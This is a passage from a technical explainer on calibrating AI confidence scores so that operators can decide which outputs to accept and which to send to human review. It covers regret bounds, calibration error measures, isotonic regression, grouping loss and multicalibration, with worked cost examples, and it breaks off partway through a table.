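Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the formula on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They estimated the regret from a calibration curve with 15 bins, then recalibrated the models and measured the actual gain. The estimate tracked the gain closely (r² = 0.88). Expected calibration error and three similar measures hardly correlated with the gain, so they are a poor guide to whether recalibration would help at a particular threshold.

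The same gap between confidence and accuracy does more harm when the stakes are higher. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) illustrates this with a model that is certain of the same outcome for everyone and slightly wrong. Suppose a score gives every output a confidence of 1 when 2% are wrong, and each review uses 1 unit. If an error loses 20 units, accepting everything loses an average of 0.4 units per output, which is less than a review uses. If an error loses 100 units, the average loss is 2 units per output, twice what reviewing everything would use.

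### Moving the threshold

If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the operator can remove all of this regret by moving the threshold to the confidence at which accuracy reaches 0.95. For the score in the table, that is 0.981. Recalibrating the score and keeping the threshold at 0.95 leads to the same decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that neither method takes less work, since both require an estimate of the calibration curve.

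Recalibration has an advantage when accuracy falls at some point as confidence rises. For the weakly calibrated score from earlier, accuracy rises from 62.7% at confidence 0.70 to 97.4% at 0.90, then falls to 93.0% at 0.96.

| Outputs accepted | Errors let through | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 only (threshold 0.95) | 350 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.96 and 0.90 (threshold 0.90) | 441 | 1,500 | 10,320 |
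| none | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 only | 91 | 6,500 | 8,320 |

No threshold on the original score does better than reviewing everything. The operator can achieve the result in the last row only after relabeling 0.96 as 0.930 and 0.90 as 0.974. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that full recalibration with the original threshold is the best policy for anyone who sees only the score, so 8,320 units is the minimum here. Any avoidable cost that remains is due to grouping loss.

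### A proof from two inequalities

In the hierarchy paper, Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The proof is short when stated in terms of losses.

The threshold policy differs from reviewing everything only on the outputs it accepts. If a share e of those is wrong, accepting them gives an average loss of 20e per output and reviewing them gives a loss of 1, so the policy is no worse as long as e is at most 5%. The policy differs from accepting everything only on the outputs it escalates. Reviewing those gives a loss of 1 per output and accepting them would give an average loss of 20 times their error rate, so the policy is no worse as long as that rate is at least 5%.

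A moderately calibrated score meets both conditions. Its error rate is at most 5% at every confidence level of 0.95 or higher, so the average error rate over the accepted outputs is also at most 5%. The error rate is above 5% at every level below 0.95.

The proof relies only on the two averages, which is a much weaker requirement than calibration at every level. A policy is harmless whenever the error rate is at most the tolerated rate among accepted outputs and at least the tolerated rate among escalated ones, even if every individual confidence is wrong. It does harm if either condition fails. With the overextreme score, whose confidences are 0.98 and 0.58, 8% of accepted outputs are wrong, which is above the tolerated rate.

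A score can be harmless and still save nothing, though. Score C, which gives confidences of 0.94 and 0.60, escalates everything. For calibrated scores, Rothblum and Yona prove the stronger result that no other threshold would do better. Raising the threshold to 0.97, for example, would also send outputs with error rates between 3% and 5% to review, and accepting those has a lower expected loss than reviewing them.

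### Accuracy just above the threshold

The GLiDE figures showed that a good average among accepted answers can hide a group that isn't safe to accept. The same can happen at a threshold set by costs. Suppose an operator accepts 900 outputs with very high confidence, of which 0.5% are wrong, and 100 just above the threshold, of which 15% are wrong. On average, 19.5 of the 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, an error rate of 1.95%.

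That is well within the tolerated 5%, and accepting all 1,000 outputs costs 390 units, compared with 1,000 for reviewing them. But the operator should have reviewed the 100 outputs near the threshold, which would have cost 100 units instead of 300 and reduced the total to 190. The regret formula gives the same difference, 20 × 0.10 = 2 units for each of the 100.

The average accuracy of accepted outputs shows whether the policy beats full review. Whether the threshold is in the right place depends on the marginal accuracy, which is the accuracy of the outputs that a small change in the threshold would move into or out of review.

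### No surprises and no regrets

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) distinguish two guarantees that perfect calibration gives a decision-maker. "No surprises" means the average loss is what it would be if every confidence score were the true probability. "No regrets" means no other way of acting on the same scores would have led to a lower average loss.

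A nearly calibrated score can produce surprise without regret, or the reverse. With the shifted score, an operator expects outputs at confidence 0.99 to cost 0.2 units each, but they cost 0.53. Accepting them is still right, so there is no regret. Regret without surprise can occur in the example with 1,000 accepted outputs. If the 900 have a confidence of 0.983 and the 100 have 0.958, the operator expects 19.5 errors and gets 19.5, so the budget is exactly right, but the operator still wastes 200 units.

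Perfect calibration gives both guarantees to every user, whatever their costs. Conversely, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that a score must be perfectly calibrated if no decision-maker could gain by reinterpreting it. A vendor whose customers set different thresholds therefore has good reason to aim for calibration over the whole scale, while an operator with a single threshold can manage with much less.

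### Why expected calibration error is hard to estimate

Real scores are only nearly calibrated, so an operator needs a measure of how far off they are. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for such a measure. It is actionable if a small value limits the loss from trusting the score, and testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate the measure.

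Expected calibration error (ECE) is actionable. Using confidence in place of actual accuracy changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the two. The gap between accuracy and the threshold is then no larger than the gap between accuracy and confidence, which is what ECE averages. Regret per output is therefore at most 20 times the ECE. The weakly calibrated score has an ECE of 0.052, which allows a regret of up to 1.04 units per output, and its actual regret is 0.37.

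ECE is hard to measure because it depends on the accuracy at each exact confidence. If confidence varies continuously, each value occurs only once in a sample, with an output that is either right or wrong. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no confidence repeats, someone could relabel each one in the sample as 1 or 0 to match its outcome. Judged by that sample, the original score appears to have an avoidable squared error of at least 1/9, however large the sample is.

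Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show how poorly the squared version of ECE can be estimated when a score can take any value in a range around 0.5. For every estimation method and sample size, there is some population on which the method's average estimate is off by about 0.125 or more. Rossellini and colleagues show that any recalibration method with a guaranteed low ECE must usually produce scores with a limited number of distinct values. A score that comes only in steps of 0.1 avoids the estimation problem because each value recurs often enough to check.

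In practice, analysts group nearby confidences into bins, but the measured error can depend on the bins they choose. Gopalan and Hu describe a score that gives every wrong output slightly less than 0.5 and every correct output slightly more. With an odd number of equal bins, all the outputs fall in the middle bin and the measured error is almost zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the wrong outputs from the correct ones, and the measured error is almost 0.5.

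Chatterjee and Barber propose an alternative that doesn't use bins. They sort the outputs by confidence, take the difference between outcome and confidence for each, and average the products of neighbouring differences. For a calibrated score, the products average out to zero. Where confidence is consistently too high or too low, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. On average, this measure never exceeds the squared ECE, and comes close to it unless the calibration error changes sharply between neighbouring confidence levels.

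### Distance from calibration

Another measure, the distance from calibration, is how much the scores would have to change, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. A finite sample is enough to estimate it, and tiny changes in the scores have only tiny effects on it. Rossellini and colleagues show that this stability makes it useless as a safeguard for decisions.

In their example, 75% of outcomes are positive, which here means that the output is correct. A score gives each correct output slightly less than 0.75 and each wrong one slightly more. Changing all the scores to 0.75 would make them perfectly calibrated, so their distance from calibration is almost zero. But suppose an error costs as much as four reviews, which puts the threshold at 0.75. The operator then accepts every wrong output and reviews every correct one. For 10,000 outputs, this costs as much as 17,500 reviews, compared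 with 10,000 for reviewing everything and 2,500 for reviewing only the wrong outputs.

### Cutoff calibration

Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For each interval of confidence, they subtract the sum of the confidences of every output in the interval from the number of those outputs that are correct, then divide by the total number of outputs, including those outside the interval. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value of this result over all intervals. It is never larger than the ECE, and it detects the problem in the 0.75 example, where it is about 0.19.

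To calculate the cutoff error, an analyst sorts the outputs by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, starting from zero. The cutoff error is the highest point of the total minus the lowest, divided by the number of outputs. For the weakly calibrated score, the total falls from 0 to −109 after the lowest group, rises to 150 after the middle group and returns to 0 after the top group. The cutoff error is therefore 259/10,000, or 0.026, which is half the ECE.

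Rossellini and colleagues prove the main result, that trusting the score loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best monotone rule. A monotone rule's decisions change in only one direction as confidence rises. Their loss scale is 20 times smaller than the units used here. The factor of 2 is needed only because their definition also allows rules that accept low-confidence cases and escalate high-confidence ones. Compared with another ordinary threshold, a factor of 1 is enough, because the two policies differ on a single interval and the possible gain there is at most that interval's calibration error.

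In the running example, switching to the best threshold can therefore save at most 20 times the cutoff error per output. For a cutoff error of 0.02, that is up to 4,000 units over 10,000 outputs, as much as score A saves compared with full review.

Rossellini and colleagues restrict the comparison to monotone rules because others tend to defy common sense. For example, nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The restriction is reasonable for weather forecasts, but less obviously so for AI confidence. A system that is overconfident on one common type of input can easily have a dip in its calibration curve, and for the weakly calibrated score such a dip was worth 1,680 units.

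The error in estimating the cutoff error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The general guarantee is very cautious, and with 10,000 outputs it ensures only that the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value with 95% probability. The error for a single interval chosen in advance is much easier to estimate accurately. If an operator checks 2,000 random outputs, and half are above the threshold with 1% of those wrong, the standard error for that interval is about 0.0016.

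### Calibration decision loss and swap regret

Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures miscalibration by its worst effect on decisions. It is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting a score instead of relabelling it in the best possible way. Gopalan and Hu show that it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Therefore, as with the ECE, no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general.

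Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show how far the relabellings must be restricted before estimation becomes possible. Estimation is possible if only increasing relabellings are allowed. It is also possible for rules that accept a few separate bands of confidence, so an operator can test whether accepting only the middle group would beat every threshold. It is impossible if all smooth relabellings are allowed, however large the sample. For increasing relabellings, they also show that a small decision loss implies a small cutoff error, so broadly the same scores count as safe under both measures.

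Bairaktari and colleagues object that such restrictions give up part of what calibration is for. They start from swap regret, which is what a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. With two actions, the possible replacements are reviewing everything that was accepted, accepting everything that was escalated, or both. Swap regret is then zero exactly when the two inequalities in the proof above hold, and cutoff calibration is enough to keep it small. The known guarantee from cutoff calibration weakens as more actions are added, such as a quick check or review by a specialist.

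A score that is merely too extreme still has an increasing calibration curve, so a monotone relabelling corrects it. The part of their objection that says monotone comparisons miss general overconfidence therefore goes too far. Their experiments do support the narrower point, since cutoff error tracked swap regret well when the best relabelling was monotone and stopped tracking it when it wasn't.

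They prove that no measure can be fully actionable and testable if people act on the exact score. They therefore have the decision-maker round the confidence to a grid, whose spacing depends on the measured error, and then treat the rounded value as the probability. Under this rule, their soft-binned calibration decision loss limits swap regret for every task, and its estimation error shrinks almost as fast as that of the cutoff error.

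The guarantee is still loose for a single operator with high stakes. It limits swap regret to four times the measured value when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Here they range over 20 units, so a measured value of 0.01 allows a regret of 0.8 units per output, nearly the cost of a review.

### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

Isotonic regression recalibrates a score by fitting the best curve that never falls. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the observed accuracy at each confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. For the weakly calibrated score, it merges the groups at 0.90 and 0.96 into one group of 8,500 outputs with an accuracy of 94.8%. That is just below the threshold, so every output goes to review and the cost falls from 12,000 units to 10,000. No threshold on the original score can do better, but merging the groups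 also removes the distinction between them that would have allowed a cost of 8,320.

Logistic recalibration, a close relative of Platt scaling, would not change the weakly calibrated score, because the intercept is already 0 and the slope is already 1. The cost would stay at 12,000. Rossellini and colleagues show more generally that Platt scaling can leave a score miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because the true curve may not have the logistic shape. With isotonic regression, the cutoff error approaches zero as the sample grows, whatever the original score looks like.

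Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer isotonic regression. With enough data, the curve it finds does about as well as the best increasing relabelling however errors are weighted, so an operator can recalibrate once and move the threshold later if the weights change. In the hate-speech experiments, isotonic regression also brought larger gains than the four other recalibration methods, including two recent and more elaborate ones, and ran at least ten times faster.

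### Thresholds for an unknown error

Sometimes an operator has only a rough idea of how large the miscalibration might be, and no curve to correct it with. Rothblum and Yona calculate the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret in that situation. One of their examples uses a risk threshold of 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.95. The best choice depends on the largest gap between confidence and accuracy that the operator expects at any level:

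| Largest expected gap | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 or more | review everything |

The threshold rises because missing an error is much worse than an unnecessary review. If the operator can limit only the average gap, the threshold rises even faster once that gap passes 0.05. Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. The cautious thresholds helped when the model had little training data, but with more data, assuming a large error removed much of the model's benefit.

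### How many outputs to check

All of these corrections depend on an estimated curve. To test how reliable such curves are, Van Calster and colleagues simulated 50 validation samples at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000, with an event rate of 50%. Although the model was exactly right, the curves from small samples were often far from the diagonal. The minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events given earlier is based partly on this result.

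For a confidence score, that advice covers the curve as a whole but not the part above the threshold, which matters most. With score A, half of all outputs are accepted, and 1% of those are wrong. A random sample of 2,000 outputs contains about 200 errors, which meets the recommendation, but only about 10 are in accepted outputs. The better a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, the fewer errors there are above the threshold to learn from.

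Finding ten errors in 1,000 accepted outputs is enough to check the first inequality, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, far below 5%. Marginal accuracy is much harder to check. In the example with 1,000 accepted outputs, a random audit of 200 would include about 20 from just above the threshold, and about three of those would be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from 3% to 38%, so the operator couldn't tell whether to accept such outputs or review them.

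Concentrating the audit just above the threshold is more efficient. If 15 of 100 outputs checked there are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate is about 9% to 24%, and the operator knows that the threshold is too low. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 93% accuracy instead of 95%, requires more than 600 checked outputs at that level, but mistakenly accepting outputs that are 93% accurate loses only 0.4 units each.

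## What pooled calibration hides

Checking more outputs at one confidence level gives a more precise estimate of their average accuracy, but the average can still be misleading if the outputs are of different kinds. Suppose a system gives a confidence of 0.96 to 1,000 outputs, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The groups could be two languages or two types of document.

| Group | Outputs | Correct | Errors | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed |
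|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 98% | 18 | 360 | 900 |
| B | 100 | 78% | 22 | 440 | 100 |
| Both | 1,000 | 96% | 40 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exactly 96% of the outputs are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated at this level. With a threshold of 0.95, the operator accepts all of them. Group B makes up a tenth of the outputs but accounts for more than half of the errors. Accepting an output from group B leads to an average loss of 4.4 units, compared with 1 unit for reviewing it.

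No threshold on the score alone can solve this, because both groups have the same score. Raising the threshold above 0.96 sends all 1,000 outputs to review and increases the cost from 800 units to 1,000. Recalibration doesn't help either, since 0.96 is already correct for the outputs as a whole. Accepting group A and reviewing group B would cost only 460 units, but the operator would need information other than the score to tell the groups apart.

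Perfect pooled calibration only weakly limits the error rate in a hidden group. If a perfectly calibrated score gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 0.96, 40 of them are wrong. Those 40 could make up an entire group, so the system could be wrong about every output in that group while the score stayed calibrated across all 1,000.

### Hidden groups in language models

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report a similar pattern in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They estimated the probability that answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, were correct, then corrected these estimates topic by topic. After the correction, answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the reasoning behind answers in this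 group considered several plausible options, only 50.0% of the final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was nearly the same in both cases.

How much this difference matters depends on the threshold. At 0.95, both groups go to review, as they should. If an error costs only 5 units, the threshold is 0.80, and accepting an answer from the better group would cost about 0.47 units on average, compared with 1 for reviewing it. The accuracy figures imply that this group contains about 61% of the answers at that confidence. Because pooled calibration hides the group, the operator reviews everything and wastes about 0.32 units per answer, averaged over both groups.

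Pooled calibration can hide poor calibration in groups that are easy to name, such as nationalities. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used the consistency of its repeated answers as its confidence. The calibration curve for all 5,000 was close to the diagonal. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so newer models may not have the same gaps. Language is another obvious category to check, since *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages across eight model families.

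Other groups don't match any label that an operator records. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for these groups by subtracting the model's confidence from the outcome for each output. Their method learns to place inputs with similar differences close together, then averages the differences among neighbours. A clearly negative average indicates a region where the model is overconfident.

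They first tried this on artificial data with three clusters. The true logit was 1 below the logit of the confidence in one cluster, equal to it in another and 1 above it in the third. At a confidence of 0.95, the accuracies are therefore 87.5%, 95% and 98.1%. The overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, even without access to the cluster labels. In tests of 12 language models on four benchmarks, hidden regions were common, but some models were wrong in much the same way on every kind of input in a benchmark. Ordinary recalibration should be enough for those models.

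### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures this hidden variation. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all confidence levels. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) takes the definition from Kull and Flach and illustrates it with a calibrated model that assigns each patient in a group a 60% risk of cancer. The actual cancer rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other.

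Let S be the confidence of an output, C the average accuracy at that confidence, Q the true probability that this particular output is correct, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

average (S − Y)² = average (S − C)² + average (C − Q)² + average (Q − Y)²

The first part is calibration loss, which recalibration can remove. The second is grouping loss. The third is irreducible loss, which would remain even if every confidence score matched the true probability that the output is correct, because outputs with a 98% chance of being correct are still sometimes wrong.

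In the example with groups A and B, calibration loss is zero. If the true probability is the same for every output within a group, grouping loss is

0.9 × (0.98 − 0.96)² + 0.1 × (0.78 − 0.96)² = 0.0036.

Irreducible loss is 0.0348, so grouping loss is only about 9% of the total squared error of 0.0384. But it accounts for a much larger share of the cost, since 340 of the 800 units come from accepting group B instead of reviewing it. A low squared error is therefore weak evidence of whether a hidden group matters for the decision.

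Recalibration doesn't change grouping loss if it only relabels the scores, because the same outputs still share a score. Merging scores can increase the loss, as happened when isotonic regression merged two levels of the weakly calibrated score.

Chen and colleagues applied isotonic regression to 17 combinations of language model, confidence method and question type. Calibration loss fell in all 17, but estimated grouping loss rose in 10. For one of them, LLaMA-7B answering questions about composers, calibration loss fell almost to zero while grouping loss nearly doubled.

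### When grouping loss changes the decision

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues make a matching split for decisions. They compare an operator's policy with that of someone who knows the true probability for every output. The operator's extra loss is the sum of calibration regret, which recalibration would remove, and grouping regret, which remains when the operator makes the best possible use of the score.

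Grouping regret comes only from outputs whose true probability is on the other side of the threshold from the average at their confidence level. At a confidence of 0.96, accepting is right on average, so only group B contributes. Its true probability is 0.17 below the threshold, and it makes up a tenth of the outputs, so the regret is 0.1 × 20 × 0.17 = 0.34 units per output.

Grouping loss does no harm to the decision if all the true probabilities at a confidence level are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose half of the outputs with a confidence of 0.60 have a true probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.30. The grouping loss is 0.09, 25 times as large as in the example with groups A and B, but the regret is zero because all of these outputs belong in review.

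The variance therefore doesn't determine the regret, but it does limit it. Let c be the average accuracy at a confidence level and V the variance of the true probabilities there. At the costs used here, Perez-Lebel and colleagues' lower bound is

grouping regret ≥ 20 × (V − V_min), or zero if V is smaller than V_min,

where V_min is (1 − c)(c − 0.95) if c is at least 0.95, and c(0.95 − c) if it is lower. V_min is the largest variance that is possible without any regret. For an average of 0.96, this largest variance occurs when 80% of the outputs have a true probability of exactly 0.95 and the other 20% are certain to be correct. It equals 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. A variance above that proves that some of the accepted outputs should have gone to review. In the example, the bound is 20 × (0.0036 − 0.0004) = 0.064 units per output.

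They also prove an upper bound, which at these costs is 10 × (√(V + (c − 0.95)²) − |c − 0.95|). The table gives both bounds for three cases. One is score B from the first comparison, which assigned 0.90 to every output.

| Confidence | True probabilities | Grouping loss | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.98 for 90%, 0.78 for 10% | 0.0036 | 0.064 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
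| 0.90 | 0.99 for half, 0.81 for half | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 for half, 0.30 for half | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

A positive lower bound proves there is a problem, but a lower bound of zero doesn't rule one out. In the second row, the lower bound is zero even though the operator reviews every output, including the half that are safe to accept.

V_min shrinks to zero as the average accuracy approaches the threshold, so any variation at the threshold causes some regret. Miscalibration, by contrast, causes little regret near the threshold, because accepting and reviewing have almost the same expected loss there. An operator who has already calibrated the score carefully around the threshold may therefore gain more from looking for different kinds of output there than from refining the curve further.

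### Estimating grouping loss

The true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can calculate grouping loss directly. The method in *Beyond calibration* estimates part of it from a sample of outputs labeled correct or wrong. It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree uses features of the input to divide the outputs into regions with different accuracy. For a neural network, these features are usually the activations in one of its last layers. The method builds the tree on one half of the sample and measures each region's accuracy on the other half, so that chance differences in the first half don't inflate the estimate.

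The variance between regions needs two corrections because it overstates the grouping loss. First, regions with the same true accuracy can have different measured accuracies in a finite sample. With 30 checked outputs per region and an accuracy of 96%, chance adds about 0.0013 to the variance, over a third of the real grouping loss in the example. Second, a bin combines slightly different confidence levels, and any difference in their true accuracies may add to the variance.

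The remaining estimate is a lower bound, because the method can't detect differences within a region. Suppose the tree puts all 100 outputs from group B into a region with 100 from group A. The accuracies are then 88% in that region and 98% in the other, and the variance between them is 0.0016, less than half the true value of 0.0036. Although a high estimate is a reason to distrust a score, the tree may produce a low one only because it used the wrong features.

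Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers. On drawings, toys, tattoos and other unusual versions of familiar objects, most of the models had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. One model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall after isotonic regression but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. The models had little or no grouping loss on a standard test set from the same source as the training images. The researchers also tested a language model that sorted questions by topic, and found grouping loss on five topics absent from its training but no evidence of it on the five it had trained on. A calibration curve that pools all outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard when the inputs are unlike the training data.

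### When recalibration is enough

In the hate-speech experiments described earlier, Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tested whether an operator can use grouping regret to decide when to go beyond recalibration. They estimated grouping regret as the midpoint between the two bounds, using 15 confidence bins with up to five regions each. For groups A and B, the midpoint would be 0.29 units, fairly close to the actual 0.34.

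They compared isotonic regression with fine-tuning, stacking and a simple form of multicalibration, which are all larger changes. Fine-tuning here meant refitting only the model's last layer. Stacking trained a second model, either a random forest or boosted trees, on the first model's internal features and its score. Where the estimated grouping regret was above a set level, multicalibration replaced the score with the observed accuracy in each region of a confidence bin. Elsewhere, it used isotonic regression.

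The estimated grouping regret predicted the gain over isotonic regression moderately well, with an r² of about 0.5 across the methods. Calibration error, squared error and AUROC each had an r² of at most 0.1. Estimated grouping and calibration regret together predicted the total gain from fine-tuning well (r² = 0.83), compared with 0.6 for calibration regret alone. The gains over isotonic regression were usually larger than predicted, as expected when the estimate captures only part of the grouping loss.

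These results support estimating where the regret comes from before choosing a remedy. Recalibration is enough if most of the estimated regret comes from miscalibration, but if most of it is grouping regret, a better recalibration method won't help and the operator has to use more information about each case. Fine-tuning and stacking brought the largest gains, but boosted trees needed about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Multicalibration needed much less computing time than those methods but gained less.

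The gains beyond recalibration were largest at thresholds near 0.5, so they may be smaller for a high-stakes operator who uses a threshold of 0.95. The models were small classifiers from the older BERT family of language models, and the researchers had access to their internal features. A customer of a commercial language model usually can't refit its last layer, but can still correct confidence by language, document type or any other recorded property.

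### Whether moderate calibration is enough

In the hierarchy paper, Van Calster and colleagues argue that developers should aim for moderate calibration because strong calibration is unrealistic. A strongly calibrated model would need the right mathematical form, estimates free of sampling error, and patient characteristics measured without error. Measurement errors can also differ between hospitals. Developers who pursue strong calibration tend to build complicated models that fit the noise in their data. Moderate calibration is achievable, and it provides the guarantee against harmful decisions proved earlier.

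The case against aiming for strong calibration is convincing, but the guarantee is narrower than the word "harmful" suggests, because it covers only the total result for the whole population. By that standard, accepting all 1,000 outputs in the example is harmless, since it saves 200 units compared with reviewing them. That total combines a saving of 540 units in group A with a loss of 340 in group B. Group B would be better off with no score and every output reviewed. The error rate among its accepted outputs is 22%, far above the 5% that the proof allows across all accepted outputs.

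How much this matters depends on whom errors harm. If they harm only a company using the score, it is better off with the score than without it, though it misses a saving of 340 units on group B. If a wrong output harms the person whose case it is, people in group B gain nothing from the benefit to people in group A.

Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that patients with the same predicted risk may include subgroups with different event rates. In one of their simulations, the strongly calibrated model had a higher net benefit than a moderately calibrated one. Gopalan and Hu discuss a model that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for a small group with a certain medical history. They would not trust it to make decisions for those patients.

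Even strong calibration would not ensure calibrated predictions for every group, because it applies only to the characteristics the model uses. If a model does not use a patient's language as an input, its predictions can be right for every combination of the characteristics it uses and still be too low for speakers of one language.

A workable position between the two levels is to require calibration within a few chosen groups. Van Calster and colleagues consider comparisons between subgroups useful, but warn that increasingly detailed subgroups become too small to give reliable results. This rules out checking every combination of characteristics, but a few large groups can still be checked. If an operator checks 50 accepted outputs from group B and finds 11 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 36%, which is enough to justify sending the group to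 review. A random sample of 50 outputs at the same confidence would contain only about five from group B, probably with one error among them. Checking ten groups this way would take 500 outputs, and any group not on the list would remain unchecked.

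## Calibrating within many overlapping groups

Checking a handful of groups one at a time works if the groups are separate, but in practice they overlap. An invoice can be handwritten, in French and for a large sum, and each of these properties may affect how far the system's confidence is off. Correcting the score for one group then changes it for parts of the others. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for overlapping groups and gives an algorithm that achieves it. The paper is concerned with fairness, and describes a lender whose model gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right on average, but it is too low for the members who are well qualified.

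### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let s be the confidence of an output and Y its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Let C be a list of groups and α a small tolerance. A score is multiaccurate if, for every group g in C,

|average of (s − Y) over g| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if, for every group g in C and every confidence v,

|average of (v − Y) over the outputs in g with s = v| ≤ α.

The original definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because some confidence levels contain too few cases to check. It also uses the true probability in place of Y, which makes little difference in large groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call the weaker condition "accuracy in expectation", but later authors named it "multiaccuracy".

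A multiaccurate score can still be overconfident for a group above the review threshold. Suppose 200 outputs from French documents are 78% correct whatever their confidence, and the score gives half of them 0.96 and the other half 0.60. Their average confidence is 0.78, so the score is multiaccurate for French documents. An operator with a threshold of 0.95 accepts 100 of them without review, and 22 of those are wrong. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level within the group, and at 0.96 confidence exceeds accuracy by 18 points.

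The list C can be very long. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want it to contain every "computationally identifiable" group, meaning one whose membership a program of some limited size can compute from the data about a case. The limit might allow any combination of four attributes, or any small decision tree. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 combinations of exactly four, nearly all of which overlap with others. One such group is handwritten French invoices above €10,000 from new customers. Outputs that turn out to be wrong normally don't qualify, because no simple program can pick them out in advance. A larger limit gives a stronger guarantee, and with no limit the score would have to equal the true probability for every distinguishable case.

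### The patching algorithm

The algorithm starts from some score and repairs it piece by piece. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with 0.5 for everyone, but an operator can start from the system's existing confidence. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.01.
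2. For every group and confidence level, calculate the bias, which is accuracy minus confidence. Square it and multiply by the share of all outputs that are in that group at that level.
3. Take the group and level with the largest result, and add the bias to the score of every output there.
4. Round again and repeat, until every group's total is below a tolerance.

In the example with groups A and B, all 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.96. Group A is 98% correct, so its result is 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036. Group B is 78% correct, so its result is 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324, nine times as large. The algorithm therefore patches B, lowering its scores from 0.96 to 0.78. All 100 outputs in B now go to review, and the total cost falls from 800 units to 460. A further patch would raise A's scores from 0.96 to 0.98 but change no decisions.

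The patch lowers the squared error by the number in step 2, because that number is the calibration loss within that set of outputs and the patch removes it. For the two groups, the squared error falls from 0.0384 to 0.0352 and then to 0.0348, so the patches together remove exactly the grouping loss of 0.0036.

This also explains why the algorithm stops. Squared error can't fall below zero, and every patch above the tolerance reduces it by at least a fixed amount, so the number of patches is limited. Rounding adds back a little error, which the proof accounts for. For a tolerance α, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also conclude that calibrating within groups hardly conflicts with accuracy. Patching any model raises its squared error by at most a small multiple of the tolerance, and a patched model that differs much from the original is more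 accurate.

A patch also cannot raise the cost at a threshold if it uses the true accuracy of the outputs it moves. It sends them to review only if their accuracy is below 0.95, and accepts them only if their accuracy is at least 0.95.

The search repeats because the groups overlap. Suppose 300 outputs have a confidence of 0.96, and the list contains two groups, French documents and handwritten documents. A hundred outputs are French only, a hundred handwritten only, and a hundred both. The system handles either property alone but does poorly on documents that have both.

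| Patch | French only (98% correct) | Both (70% correct) | Handwritten only (98% correct) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 680 |
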